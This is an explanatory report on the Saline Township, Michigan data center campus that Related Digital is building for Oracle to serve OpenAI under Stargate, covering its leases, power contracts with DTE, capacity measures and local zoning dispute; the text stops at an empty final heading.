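# The Saline Township data center in the OpenAI and Oracle computing buildout

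## Who builds, leases and uses the campus, and how its size is measured

The Barn is a data center campus under construction in Saline Township, Michigan, outside Ann Arbor. The developer Related Digital is building it for Oracle, the database and cloud-computing company, which will use it to serve only OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A data center of this kind holds tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which AI companies need to train new models and run finished ones for users. The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's name for its AI data center program with Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and others. The partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion, 10-gigawatt program. It had seven US sites by April 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits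 and company statements.

OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced the Michigan plan on October 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) counts the campus toward the 4.5-gigawatt agreement, the July 2025 contract under which Oracle develops additional US capacity for OpenAI. Related Digital (2025) described three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each, about 38 acres in total, on a 250-acre site with more than a gigawatt of capacity. The campus is named after a historic red barn that the developer is keeping at the entrance on Michigan Avenue. A closed loop of liquid will carry heat from the computers to the outside air, so the campus should use about as much water as an office building, according to Oracle (2026). This design saves water but uses more electricity, because air cooling is less efficient than evaporating water.

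### The chain from landlord to OpenAI

RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, which Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone formed for this one project, legally owns the campus. The site's electricity contract, as posted on the legal-documents website Law Insider, names the company as "the developer, land owner and lessor". Related Digital and Blackstone funds provided equity, and bond investors led by funds of the asset manager PIMCO lent the rest (Related Digital, 2026). The owner must deliver finished buildings to Oracle in return for rent, and has hired Walbridge, a Detroit construction company, to build them.

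This account of the lease terms comes from KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency that rated the project's bonds. KBRA counts four buildings, one "Core" and three "Compute", each with its own lease. The tenant is Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, and its parent, Oracle Corporation, guarantees the leases. All four are triple-net leases, meaning the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. The tenant's obligations are unusually broad because the landlord has no duty to maintain even the structure of the buildings after construction ends.

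Oracle also bears some of the risk of delay, because rent starts on a fixed date and Oracle cannot cancel the lease if a building is late. If construction ran far enough behind, Oracle would owe rent on space it could not yet use. KBRA thinks this is unlikely because the builder's schedule leaves a substantial cushion before the rent dates, and Related Digital's parent company has given a limited guaranty during construction. Still, these terms explain why the project's lenders look mostly at Oracle's credit. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing of an Oracle-backed Michigan campus, counts that deal among those in which the bond "tracks the tenant's own credit".

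Josh Pitcock, a senior vice president at Oracle, wrote in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (2025), on the day the state approved the power contracts, that Oracle will operate the data center "once it's delivered and provisioned" and equip it for "our customer, OpenAI". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. SoftBank, rather than Oracle, is to own the hardware at two of the seven Stargate locations, in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio.

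The computers are worth more than the buildings. Project materials reported by The Sun Times News (2026) put the investment at more than $16 billion, excluding computing equipment. Oracle valued the whole project at $43 billion when it applied for a local tax break, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). The difference is roughly $27 billion, most of it presumably for Oracle's machines. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from documents with different purposes, but it is close to an independent rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $26 billion of servers and networking for each gigawatt that reaches the computers, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

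Oracle also buys the campus's electricity, through a subsidiary called Green Chile Ventures LLC. The utility DTE Energy supplies all of it. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) gives the contracted load as 1,383 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt) and the minimum term as 19 years. Green Chile must pay for at least 80 percent of that load even if the computers draw less. It must also pay for a large battery installation, which DTE will own.

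OpenAI pays Oracle to use the computers on the campus but owns neither the chips nor the buildings. The tenant, the guarantor and the electricity customer are all Oracle companies, so on the published terms OpenAI owes nothing directly to the landlord or to DTE. The amount OpenAI pays for this campus is not public. Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret for individual data centers.

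Oracle's leases run much longer than its 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, which is worth a reported $300 billion or more over five years. TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals* quotes a company filing that put Oracle's additional lease commitments at $248 billion as of November 30, 2025, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of fifteen to nineteen years. If OpenAI stopped paying or declined to renew, Oracle would still owe rent and a minimum power bill in Saline Township. Oracle could sublet the space, or transfer the leases to an outside company if the landlord agreed, but it would have to find a company to take them, and by then the chips might be several generations old.

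Oracle has found ways to shift some of this burden to customers in newer deals. In early 2026 it said that, for most of the equipment in its latest large AI contracts, customers would either pay in advance so that Oracle could buy the chips or buy the chips themselves and supply them. Oracle was speaking of its recent contracts in general. Epoch AI still listed Oracle as the owner of Saline's chips in May 2026, though the listing would not show a customer's prepayment.

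### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

The industry measures the size of large data centers by electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the demand of nearly a million homes. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) describes the figure as "shorthand for how much electricity a facility can draw". More electricity means more chips, so the figure also gives a rough idea of computing capacity. It can mislead, however, because companies measure at two different points.

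Facility power is all the electricity a campus can draw, including what goes to cooling and lighting. IT power is the part that reaches the computers. Epoch AI converts between them with a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. A campus with hot summers and no evaporative cooling has a ratio toward the high end, because its chillers use the most power on the days when demand peaks.

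The difference between IT power and facility power matters when comparing Saline Township with the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas. Vantage, the Texas site's developer, advertises 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that the campus would need about 2 GW in total, after allowing for the Texas heat and closed-loop cooling. The same survey lists Saline Township at 1.4 GW of facility power. On Epoch AI's figures for total power, the Texas campus is therefore about 40 percent larger, even though 1.4 GW is quoted for both.

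DTE's contract for Saline is for 1,383 MW, while KBRA describes a 974 MW campus without specifying the measure. Dividing DTE's figure by 1.4 gives 988 MW, the IT power that Epoch AI lists. KBRA's number is so close to this that it probably refers to IT power too. The match with Epoch AI's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Epoch AI seems to have applied its default ratio to the contract. The 988 MW figure therefore doesn't show how efficient the cooling at Saline will be.

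Outsiders can check such figures once a site is far enough along. The cooling units stand outside the buildings, so analysts can count their fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat they remove. Epoch AI calculates that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Analysts can also use permits for backup generators, since many operators install enough generators to carry the full load. In Saline Township, that method would greatly underestimate the campus's power. The construction magazine ENR reports that the design relies on batteries for backup and has only 12 emergency generators, while a campus of this scale would normally need nearly 600.

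Power alone is a poor measure of how much computing a site can do, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt. Epoch AI therefore measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on the chip's data sheet, then divides by the same specification for one H100, about 1.98 quadrillion. For example, the developer of the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, disclosed a count of 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in each of eight buildings. Those 400,000 chips come to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, so each Blackwell counts for about two and a half.

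For sites without chips, Epoch AI has to guess which ones the owner will buy, so its projections in H100-equivalents can change a lot even when nothing changes at the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) assigns 140 MW of IT power to each of ten planned buildings. The first five get about 308,000 H100-equivalents each. The last five, due later and presumably with newer chips, get between 414,000 and 420,000, about a third more for the same power. The total for the Shackelford campus also fell from 4.2 million in Epoch AI's April survey to 3.6 million in July, while the IT power stayed at 1.4 GW.

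The unit is also biased toward training. Epoch AI based it on 8-bit floating-point performance because, as far as it knows, most leading companies train their models in that format. When they run finished models, they more often use smaller formats, such as 4-bit integers, and two chips with the same 8-bit rate may perform differently in those formats. The peak rate on a data sheet also leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which limit performance on real jobs.

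### From land to working computers

A site passes through several stages before it does any computing, and announcements often give the date of one stage as the date of another. The developer first needs land and permission to build on it, then a power contract. Related Digital planned to start construction in early 2026 if the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC), the state regulator, approved DTE's contracts. Several other Stargate developers avoided the wait for a grid connection by planning on-site power, usually from natural gas.

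Construction ends when the developer hands over the finished building to the tenant. The building then has power, cooling and floor space but no working computers. Oracle brings in racks, the tall cabinets that hold the chips. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation holds 72 chips, and a building like those at Abilene takes about 700 racks. Crews must connect each rack to power, coolant and the network, and test it before customers can rely on it.

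Epoch AI allows six months for this work. State filings for the first Shackelford building list February 2027 as the end of construction, so Epoch AI expects the building to be fully operational in August 2027. Vantage's own delivery date for the building was late 2026. All three dates could be right, but only the August 2027 estimate is for when OpenAI can use the whole building.

The final stage is full load, and its timing can depend on the utility. DTE is to supply the maximum load at Saline by December 2027, with a possible one-year extension. Epoch AI uses the end of that extension as its date for all three buildings. That date is cautious for the complete campus and a poor guide to when the first computers will start.

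How useful a half-finished campus is depends on the computing it does. Training a large model is one job spread over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. It needs a large block of similar chips in one place with very fast links between them, and a fault in one rack can hold up all the others. Distance from users hardly matters. Running a finished model, called inference, involves separate requests, each of which a rack or less can usually answer. An operator can therefore start inference on the first working racks and spread requests over several sites, but it needs those racks available day and night, with enough capacity for the busiest hours.

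A first building at Saline could thus be useful for inference and smaller training jobs well before it could host one of OpenAI's largest training runs. According to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, the company was running early training and inference at Abilene within about two months of Oracle's first rack deliveries. The rest of that site was still under construction.

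## January to October 2025: Stargate, the Oracle contract and the choice of Michigan

OpenAI and SoftBank launched Stargate on January 21, 2025, and named Texas as its only location. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

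The launch announcement gave no figure in gigawatts. The 10 GW now attached to the $500 billion may come from a February 6 press briefing, where OpenAI outlined plans for five to ten campuses of roughly 1 GW each, according to Deseret News (2025). By July OpenAI was describing a January commitment to put $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts". It has measured its progress against that figure since, although the low end of the February plan was about 5 GW.

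### Microsoft gives up its exclusive role

Until the launch, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing capacity as well as its biggest investor, NBC San Diego reported. Microsoft (2025) announced the same day that it would instead have a right of first refusal on new capacity, meaning that OpenAI could use another cloud company only if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity itself. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training models.

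The change followed tensions over pace, as Chris McKay wrote in *Microsoft is No Longer OpenAI's Exclusive Cloud Provider*. OpenAI wanted a lot of computing capacity quickly. At an event at the Abilene campus in September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that everything the partners were building would still fall short of the demand for ChatGPT alone (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*). Altman was promoting the program and had good reason to play up demand, but OpenAI was by then signing contracts that only make sense if it believed something similar.

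Microsoft still held its right of first refusal when OpenAI signed with Oracle in July, so it presumably declined that business or waived its claim. It gave up the right altogether on October 28, 2025, two days before the Saline Township announcement. In exchange for this and other changes, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, nearly as much as the Oracle contract is worth. Microsoft remained one of OpenAI's largest suppliers as OpenAI added others.

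### The July contract with Oracle

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* announced the contract behind the Michigan campus. Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 GW of US capacity on top of the campus already under construction in Abilene. Together, the two came to over 5 GW and would run more than 2 million chips. The 4.5 GW was about a quarter of the data center capacity then operating in the United States, according to w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle*.

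OpenAI gave no price in July. On September 10, the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was for $300 billion of computing over about five years. OpenAI confirmed the deal that day, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) put the value at more than $300 billion "over the next five years" and described the capacity as "up to" 4.5 GW, a qualification it had not made in July. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 4.5 GW Oracle must deliver.

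The dates are a little uncertain too. The Journal's sources said the contract takes effect in 2027, so a five-year term would end in 2031 or 2032. If the term began with OpenAI's September announcement, it would end in 2030. A 2027 start fits the construction schedule better, since DTE isn't due to supply the full load at Saline until December 2027.

The contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annual revenue was about $10 billion when the Journal reported the deal, as TechSpot noted. OpenAI had told investors in 2024 that it did not expect a profit until 2029 and could lose as much as $44 billion before then. The first bills will probably be smaller than the average. Oninvest's *Oracle signs one of the largest cloud contracts in history with OpenAI* connects the contract to a June 2025 filing, in which Oracle disclosed a deal with an unnamed customer that it expected to bring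 in more than $30 billion a year starting in 2027. If Oracle collected $30 billion in the first year and $300 billion over five, the remaining four years would have to average $67.5 billion. Rising payments would make sense if OpenAI pays for computing as campuses open, but neither company has published a payment schedule.

Oracle reported in September that it had added $317 billion in future contract revenue, and its shares rose by more than 42 percent the next day. The OpenAI contract must account for most of that sum. Oracle's investors were therefore counting on payments that OpenAI could make only if it grew several times larger.

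### Doubts about money and pace

People had questioned Stargate's funding from the beginning. Elon Musk, who owns the competing AI company xAI, wrote in January that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was "wrong, as you surely know". McKay, in *OpenAI Signs 4.5GW Datacenter Capacity Partnership with Oracle*, quotes both men and takes the July contract as a sign that Altman had not been bluffing. The contract is weak evidence of that, because it commits OpenAI to pay Oracle in later years and has little bearing on how much cash SoftBank had raised by January.

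By May the financing talks were running into trouble over US tariffs, which threatened to raise the cost of server racks, chips and cooling equipment, according to TechRepublic's *$100B Stargate AI Project From OpenAI and SoftBank Stalls* (2025). Meanwhile, work at Abilene continued under Oracle. Six months after the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that the new Stargate company had not completed a deal for a single data center. According to the summary of the article in OODA Loop's *SoftBank and OpenAI’s $500 Billion AI Project Struggles to Get Off Ground*, the company had sharply cut its near-term plans, and SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over important terms.

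On August 7, SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said at an earnings briefing that Stargate was taking longer than expected because SoftBank was still seeking agreement among the partners. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We need to take our time to prepare a model case for Stargate". He expected "concrete" negotiations over a first site to begin soon.

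SoftBank admitted this sixteen days after OpenAI had announced over 5 GW under development. Both statements could be true because "Stargate" had come to mean two things. In January it was a company that would raise money and build. In the July announcement OpenAI called it an "overarching AI infrastructure platform", a label for its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank, the cloud company CoreWeave and others. The Oracle partnership could proceed without the joint company because Oracle could lease campuses from outside developers and sell the computing to OpenAI under its own contract. Gardizy (2026) reported for The Information that the joint company had no staff by February 2026.

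The doubters were largely right about the company presented at the White House, but this mattered little for Michigan because the money for Saline comes from the landlord's investors and from Oracle. Musk's question still applied, but now it was whether Oracle could pay for the computers and whether OpenAI could then pay Oracle. Oracle did not announce until November 2026 that it had secured all the funding it needed for the contract.

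At the Abilene event in September 2025, Altman answered the second part by pointing to the chip maker Nvidia, which had signed a letter of intent the day before to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure. He said the arrangement would let OpenAI pay for chips over time, as revenue came in, rather than all at once. It would not reduce the total OpenAI had to pay, and a letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw.

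### How Michigan got onto the list

OpenAI publicly began its search for sites on January 31, 2025, when it posted a request for proposals on land and power and a separate call for architects and engineers. A week later it named 16 states under consideration. Axios' *Stargate alliance makes short list of states for data center buildout* (2025) lists them, and neither Michigan nor New Mexico is included, though both had a Stargate site by the end of October.

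Michigan appeared in press reports in July, when Bloomberg covered the Oracle contract. Bloomberg reported that Oracle was looking at sites in Texas, Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming, while OpenAI was considering New Mexico, Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Deal with Oracle to Scale Up U.S. Cloud Infrastructure*. Oracle, or a developer working with it, may therefore have proposed Michigan. This is weak evidence, because New Mexico was on OpenAI's list and still became an Oracle site.

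Oracle committed to supplying the capacity before it and OpenAI had chosen the sites. Briefly's *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule* quotes an Oracle statement that the companies chose sites and delivery dates together after signing the contract. A supplier in that position mainly needs land where a very large power connection is available soon. When OpenAI announced the Saline site, it emphasized that DTE could serve the campus with existing, unused transmission capacity.

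On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five sites, the first they had chosen from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states. They called the selection process rigorous but published no criteria. SoftBank got two of the sites, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. Oracle got the other three, in Shackelford County, Texas, Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and a Midwest location that the companies had not yet named.

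OpenAI disclosed on October 22 that the unnamed Midwestern site was in Wisconsin, with Vantage as the developer. It announced the Saline Township site separately on October 30, after the township had settled a lawsuit over the site. The companies had promised in September to add locations beyond the first five, but OpenAI did not say in October whether Saline came from the 300 proposals or reached Oracle another way.

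OpenAI updated its running total with each announcement:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI announced | Planned capacity | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Stargate | No figure at launch; later given as 10 GW | $500 billion over four years |
| July 22 | Oracle agreement | Over 5 GW | No new total |
| September 23 | Five sites | Nearly 7 GW | Over $400 billion over three years |
| October 30 | Saline Township | Over 8 GW | More than $450 billion over three years |

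The October increase was a little over 1 GW and about $50 billion, which, given the rounding, is roughly consistent with Oracle's $43 billion valuation of the Saline project. The September increase is harder to interpret because OpenAI included its projects with CoreWeave in that total without giving their size.

All of this is planned capacity. OpenAI said in September that it would secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule, meaning that it would have sites and partners lined up. When OpenAI announced the Saline site, no Stargate campus outside Abilene was running its models. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that plans for the US sites totaled over 9 GW.

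### Fitting Saline into 4.5 gigawatts

In September, the partners announced that Oracle's three new sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene could deliver over 5.5 GW, a gigawatt more than Oracle's whole agreement with OpenAI. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced another gigawatt in Saline Township "as part of" the same agreement. On a plain reading, Oracle was planning to build far more capacity than it had sold to OpenAI.

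Much of the excess comes from one badly written sentence. In the fact sheet that Oracle (2025) prepared for the same day, now on the website of the local congressman, Jodey Arrington, the 5.5 GW covers the three new sites, the expansion and the existing Abilene campus. Oracle was also one of the three companies behind the joint announcement, which SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* (2025) reproduces, so it backed both versions on the same day.

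The fact sheet is almost certainly correct to include Abilene in Oracle's 5.5 GW. Adding the 1.5 GW from SoftBank's two sites gives 7 GW, and OpenAI's total for the entire program, including Abilene, was "nearly 7". If Abilene's 1.2 GW were additional, the total would have been above 8 GW before Saline was announced. E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites* also includes Abilene in the 5.5 GW.

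Without Abilene, the three new sites and the expansion total about 4.3 GW. This is just under the 4.5 GW in the contract, so the September plans and the July agreement match after all. The remaining capacity, about 0.2 GW, is too little for Saline, which needs about 1 GW counting only its IT power.

Oracle may have wanted spare capacity. A company that owes its customer 4.5 GW has good reason to line up more, because some sites will be late and others will be smaller than planned. The September wording was cautious, describing sites that "can deliver" the capacity and only a "potential" expansion at Abilene. OpenAI's total supports this explanation, since it rose by more than a gigawatt in October as OpenAI added Saline to its existing plans and had not yet removed anything.

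Alternatively, Saline may have replaced capacity that Oracle never built. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the two companies had abandoned the 600 MW expansion near Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that other Stargate campuses would supply those 600 MW instead. It also quotes the Bloomberg reporter Ed Ludlow, who wrote that the 4.5 GW remained on track, with additional projects "including a site near Detroit", presumably Saline. The timing counts against this explanation, because nobody had announced in October 2025 that the expansion was off, though the companies may have had private doubts about it.

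The figures probably also mix IT power with facility power, so adding them would not give a meaningful total. Vantage's figure for Shackelford is IT power, while OpenAI's "more than one gigawatt" for Saline, taken literally, has to be facility power.

The capacities of Oracle's four new sites make it somewhat more likely that the 4.5 GW in the contract refers to IT power. Shackelford has 1.4 GW of IT power and Saline about 1 GW. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* lists the Wisconsin campus at 902 MW. Oracle's fact sheet gives no capacity for New Mexico, but subtracting the other items from the 4.3 GW leaves roughly 1.4 GW. If all four numbers are IT power, they add up to about 4.7 GW, close to what Oracle sold. The same campuses would need at least 5.7 GW of facility power, well beyond the contract. The case isn't strong, because it depends on the Wisconsin and New Mexico figures, and nobody has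 said which kind of power either one measures.

Saline's share of the 4.5 GW is about 22 percent if the contract is measured in IT power and 31 percent if it is measured in facility power. At a uniform price per gigawatt, OpenAI would pay Oracle between $66 billion and $92 billion for Saline over five years, though the actual price may well differ from site to site.

Without Saline and the abandoned expansion, Oracle's other three new sites come to about 3.7 GW, roughly 0.8 GW less than the 4.5 GW contract. Oracle said in March 2026 that it had "completed leasing for the additional 4.5GW", as quoted in Capacity's *Oracle and OpenAI abandon Texas AI data centre expansion*, but it did not list the leases. Unless they include a large site that Oracle has not made public, the company can't reach 4.5 GW without Saline. The campus may have been spare capacity in October 2025, but by the following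 spring Oracle probably needed most of it.

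## September 2025 to late 2026: local consent, permits and a gigawatt from the grid

On September 10, 2025, the Saline Township board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the project, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The vote came seven weeks before OpenAI announced the campus. Two days after the vote, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued the township in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. They accused it of exclusionary zoning, which they said the Michigan Constitution forbids. Exclusionary zoning occurs when "a community unreasonably excludes a legitimate land use", according to the complaint, as quoted by Planet Detroit (2025).

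The township, which has 2,277 residents, soon settled. On October 1 the board and the planning commission met with lawyers in closed session for more than two hours. The board then approved a settlement, with only its supervisor, Jim Marion, opposed, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. At least three of the five members had changed their votes in three weeks. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, said that "this was not a choice between do we want it or not", WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reported. He pointed to what could happen to the township and the land otherwise, presumably meaning that if the township lost in court, it could get the data center anyway and have less say over the terms.

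Judge Julia Owdziej signed the agreement, as Sheldon reported in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*. It is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce like any other ruling. The version filed on October 15 includes $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for a farmland preservation trust and $2 million for a community investment fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The $14 million total is less than 0.1% of the project's $16 billion cost, excluding computers.

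Oracle's subsidiary Green Chile Ventures signed its power contracts with DTE on October 22, a week after the settlement filing, and OpenAI announced the campus on October 30.

Some residents tried to undo the settlement. Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, asked to intervene in the case. She alleged that the township had not voted in public to settle, and her lawyer argued that the judgment created a form of conditional zoning that the township's ordinance bars. A county judge denied her motion, Planet Detroit reported. On January 28, 2026, she and other residents filed a separate complaint asking a court to order the township to carry out its legal duties. A zoning vote the same month blocked a referendum on the project, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026).

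Construction went ahead despite this, and in April 2026 Related Digital and Blackstone said that "major construction" was well underway and on schedule, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center*.

### Wetlands and water

Related Digital also needed a state permit for work affecting wetlands, a stream and a floodplain. A virtual hearing on the application took place on December 18, 2025, the day the MPSC approved the power contracts, as Mathews reported in *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (2025). A refusal could have forced the developer to redraw the site plan. The permit process doesn't seem to have delayed the project much, since the companies reported being on schedule four months later.

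Cooling water was even less likely to delay the campus, because its closed loop doesn't need a large new supply. The neighbors worried more about their wells. Under the settlement, the company has to pay to fix any wells that run dry because of the data center's operations, according to WEMU.

### What Oracle has to pay DTE

DTE Electric (2025), the DTE subsidiary that runs the utility, filed two contracts with the MPSC on October 31, then withdrew the application and refiled it on November 3. Both contracts are between DTE and Green Chile, one for the electricity supply and the other for the batteries.

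The campus is to start drawing power in January 2027 and reach full load by December. Oracle can choose to postpone the whole ramp-up, or individual steps in it, by up to 12 months in total. It can't reduce the maximum load, even if it never needs that much.

The filing also shows that DTE expects the campus to use about 5.0 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in 2027 and 10.9 million in 2028, the first full year. The 2027 figure is 46 percent of the 2028 figure, about what a steady climb from January to December would produce. So DTE is planning for the load to rise throughout 2027, and OpenAI could get useful amounts of computing well before December. But the forecast assumes the fastest ramp the contract allows, and Oracle will draw that much power only if it has working computers to use it.

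Oracle could have bought electricity on DTE's ordinary rate for large industrial users, called D11. It pays that rate under the new contract too, but on stricter terms:

| Term | Standard D11 contract | Saline Township contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years | About 19 years, to February 28, 2045, with two optional ten-year renewals |
| Minimum billed demand | 50 to 65 percent, depending on the charge | 80 percent |
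| Payment for leaving early | No explicit provision | Minimum charges until ten years after full load, and generally at least two years' worth |

DTE bills large users for both the energy they use and their demand, the highest power they draw. At full load, Green Chile will pay for at least 1,106 MW of demand every month, 80 percent of 1,383 MW. In a worked example in the filing, the minimum is $19.0 million a month, or $228 million a year, at the D11 rates then in force. If Oracle left in May 2029, it would owe another $1.9 billion. The exit payment shrinks each month until December 2035, then stays at $457 million until early 2043.

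These promises depend on the ability of the company behind them to pay. The contracts call for a guaranty from Green Chile's parent and, depending on the parent's credit rating, a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not. DTE's testimony gives neither the rating that would trigger the letter of credit nor its amount. DTE is thus relying largely on Oracle's credit, as the landlord's lenders are.

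Oracle must also pay for the batteries. The first three projects cost an average of $14.40 per kilowatt per month (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2026). If the rest cost the same per kilowatt, Oracle will owe about $239 million a year for 1,383 MW of batteries, slightly more than its minimum payment for the electricity supply. Its fixed electricity costs would then total about $470 million a year, before it recovers some of the battery cost from the wholesale market.

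OpenAI might pay Oracle $13 billion to $18 billion a year for computing at Saline, if the 4.5-gigawatt agreement has a uniform price per gigawatt. The fixed power costs would be around 3 percent of that. A few months without power would cost Oracle far more than the strictest terms in DTE's contract, so Oracle had good reason to accept those terms in exchange for an early connection.

### How the campus can do without a new power plant

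The campus needed generation as well as DTE's spare transmission capacity. A utility's generation has to provide enough energy over the whole year and enough capacity for the few hours when demand is highest.

DTE can supply the energy by running existing plants for more hours and buying power from others, but it told the MPSC that its existing resources would not provide enough capacity in some seasons once the campus was running. It decided to fill the gap with batteries, which charge when power is plentiful and discharge when it is scarce.

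The rules of the regional grid operator, MISO, favor this choice. MISO credits each type of resource for the share of its rated power that can be counted on when supplies are tight. In summer 2030, that share should be 96 percent for batteries, 11 percent for wind and 5 percent for solar. The 1,383 MW of batteries would therefore count as about 1,330 MW, a little less than the campus's maximum load, so DTE is presumably also counting on spare capacity elsewhere.

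Batteries were also quick to arrange because DTE had already asked developers for proposals in May 2025 to meet an earlier commitment. The bids were due in June, four months before DTE signed with Oracle. DTE took the highest-scoring projects for its existing customers and planned to use the remaining viable ones for Saline.

The Saline data center gets its power from a utility that already has plants, lines and more than a million customers to share its costs. Oracle therefore did not need anyone to build a gas plant first, unlike at several other Stargate sites. Oracle later ran into power problems in New Mexico and Wisconsin.

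Still, the supply depends on DTE getting several large projects built by 2027. DTE expected to spend about $300 million on a substation for the campus, and connecting the campus and the batteries required about $200 million of transmission work. The MPSC approved the first 332 MW of batteries on March 27, 2026. They are being built at three sites in Branch, Montcalm and Gratiot Counties, all due to operate by the second quarter of 2027. DTE said it would seek separate approval for the remaining 1,051 MW, about three-quarters of the total.

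The battery storage agreement is probably the most important condition on Saline's power supply. Under the contracts, if the agreement ends, loses approval or changes in certain ways, DTE and Green Chile must first try to agree on a new schedule or on payment for replacement power. If they can't, DTE alone decides how much power it can supply and when. Green Chile can then accept the slower schedule or leave and pay any exit fee it owes.

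The companies have given different accounts of who pays for the batteries. In April 2026, Related Digital and Blackstone said Oracle would finance all of the battery storage, according to Michigan Public. A June release said the project would pay. Under the contract, DTE will own about 65 percent of the batteries and hire the rest from other companies, and Green Chile will repay the full cost of each project over 15 years, including DTE's usual return on its investment. So DTE puts up the money for its own batteries, and Oracle pays it back. Green Chile also receives any net market revenue from them, while DTE operates them for the benefit of its grid, as the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) noted.

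The arrangement doesn't rule out new power plants later. DTE plans to retire two units of its Monroe plant in 2028, the year the campus should first run at full load, and the other two in 2032. It said it would not delay these retirements for Oracle. It must also build renewables as its sales grow. DTE put off deciding what to build until its next long-term resource plan, due by December 2026.

On October 1, 2026, the MPSC approved a 20-year contract for another very large user, a 1 GW Google data center near Detroit's airport, as House reported in *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (2026). Google expects to start drawing power in late 2027, when Saline is due to reach full load. Saline's contract came first and DTE has committed to supply it, but a third developer might find much less spare capacity.

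### A quarter of what?

Michigan Public puts the campus at about 25 percent of DTE's "current peak capacity", but it probably confused peak demand with total sales. DTE expected to sell about 40 million MWh to its other customers in 2028, and the campus would add 27 percent to that.

The campus's share of DTE's peak demand should be smaller. If 1,383 MW were 25 percent of the peak, the peak would be about 5.5 GW. But 40 million MWh a year is an average of 4.6 GW, and demand on a hot afternoon is usually far above the average in a region with a lot of air conditioning. If the peak is 1.5 to 2 times the average, the campus would equal 15 to 20 percent of it, though this is a rough estimate and the true share could be lower.

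Because the load is so large, the Michigan Public Service Commission set a condition that if a power shortage forces DTE to cut off customers, it must reduce the data center's supply before interrupting anyone else's. The commission says Michigan has not had such a cutoff for lack of generation since the MISO market began. OpenAI therefore faces a small risk of losing computing on short notice, which would probably matter more for a service with users waiting than for a training run that can resume from a saved copy.

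### The $300 million in savings

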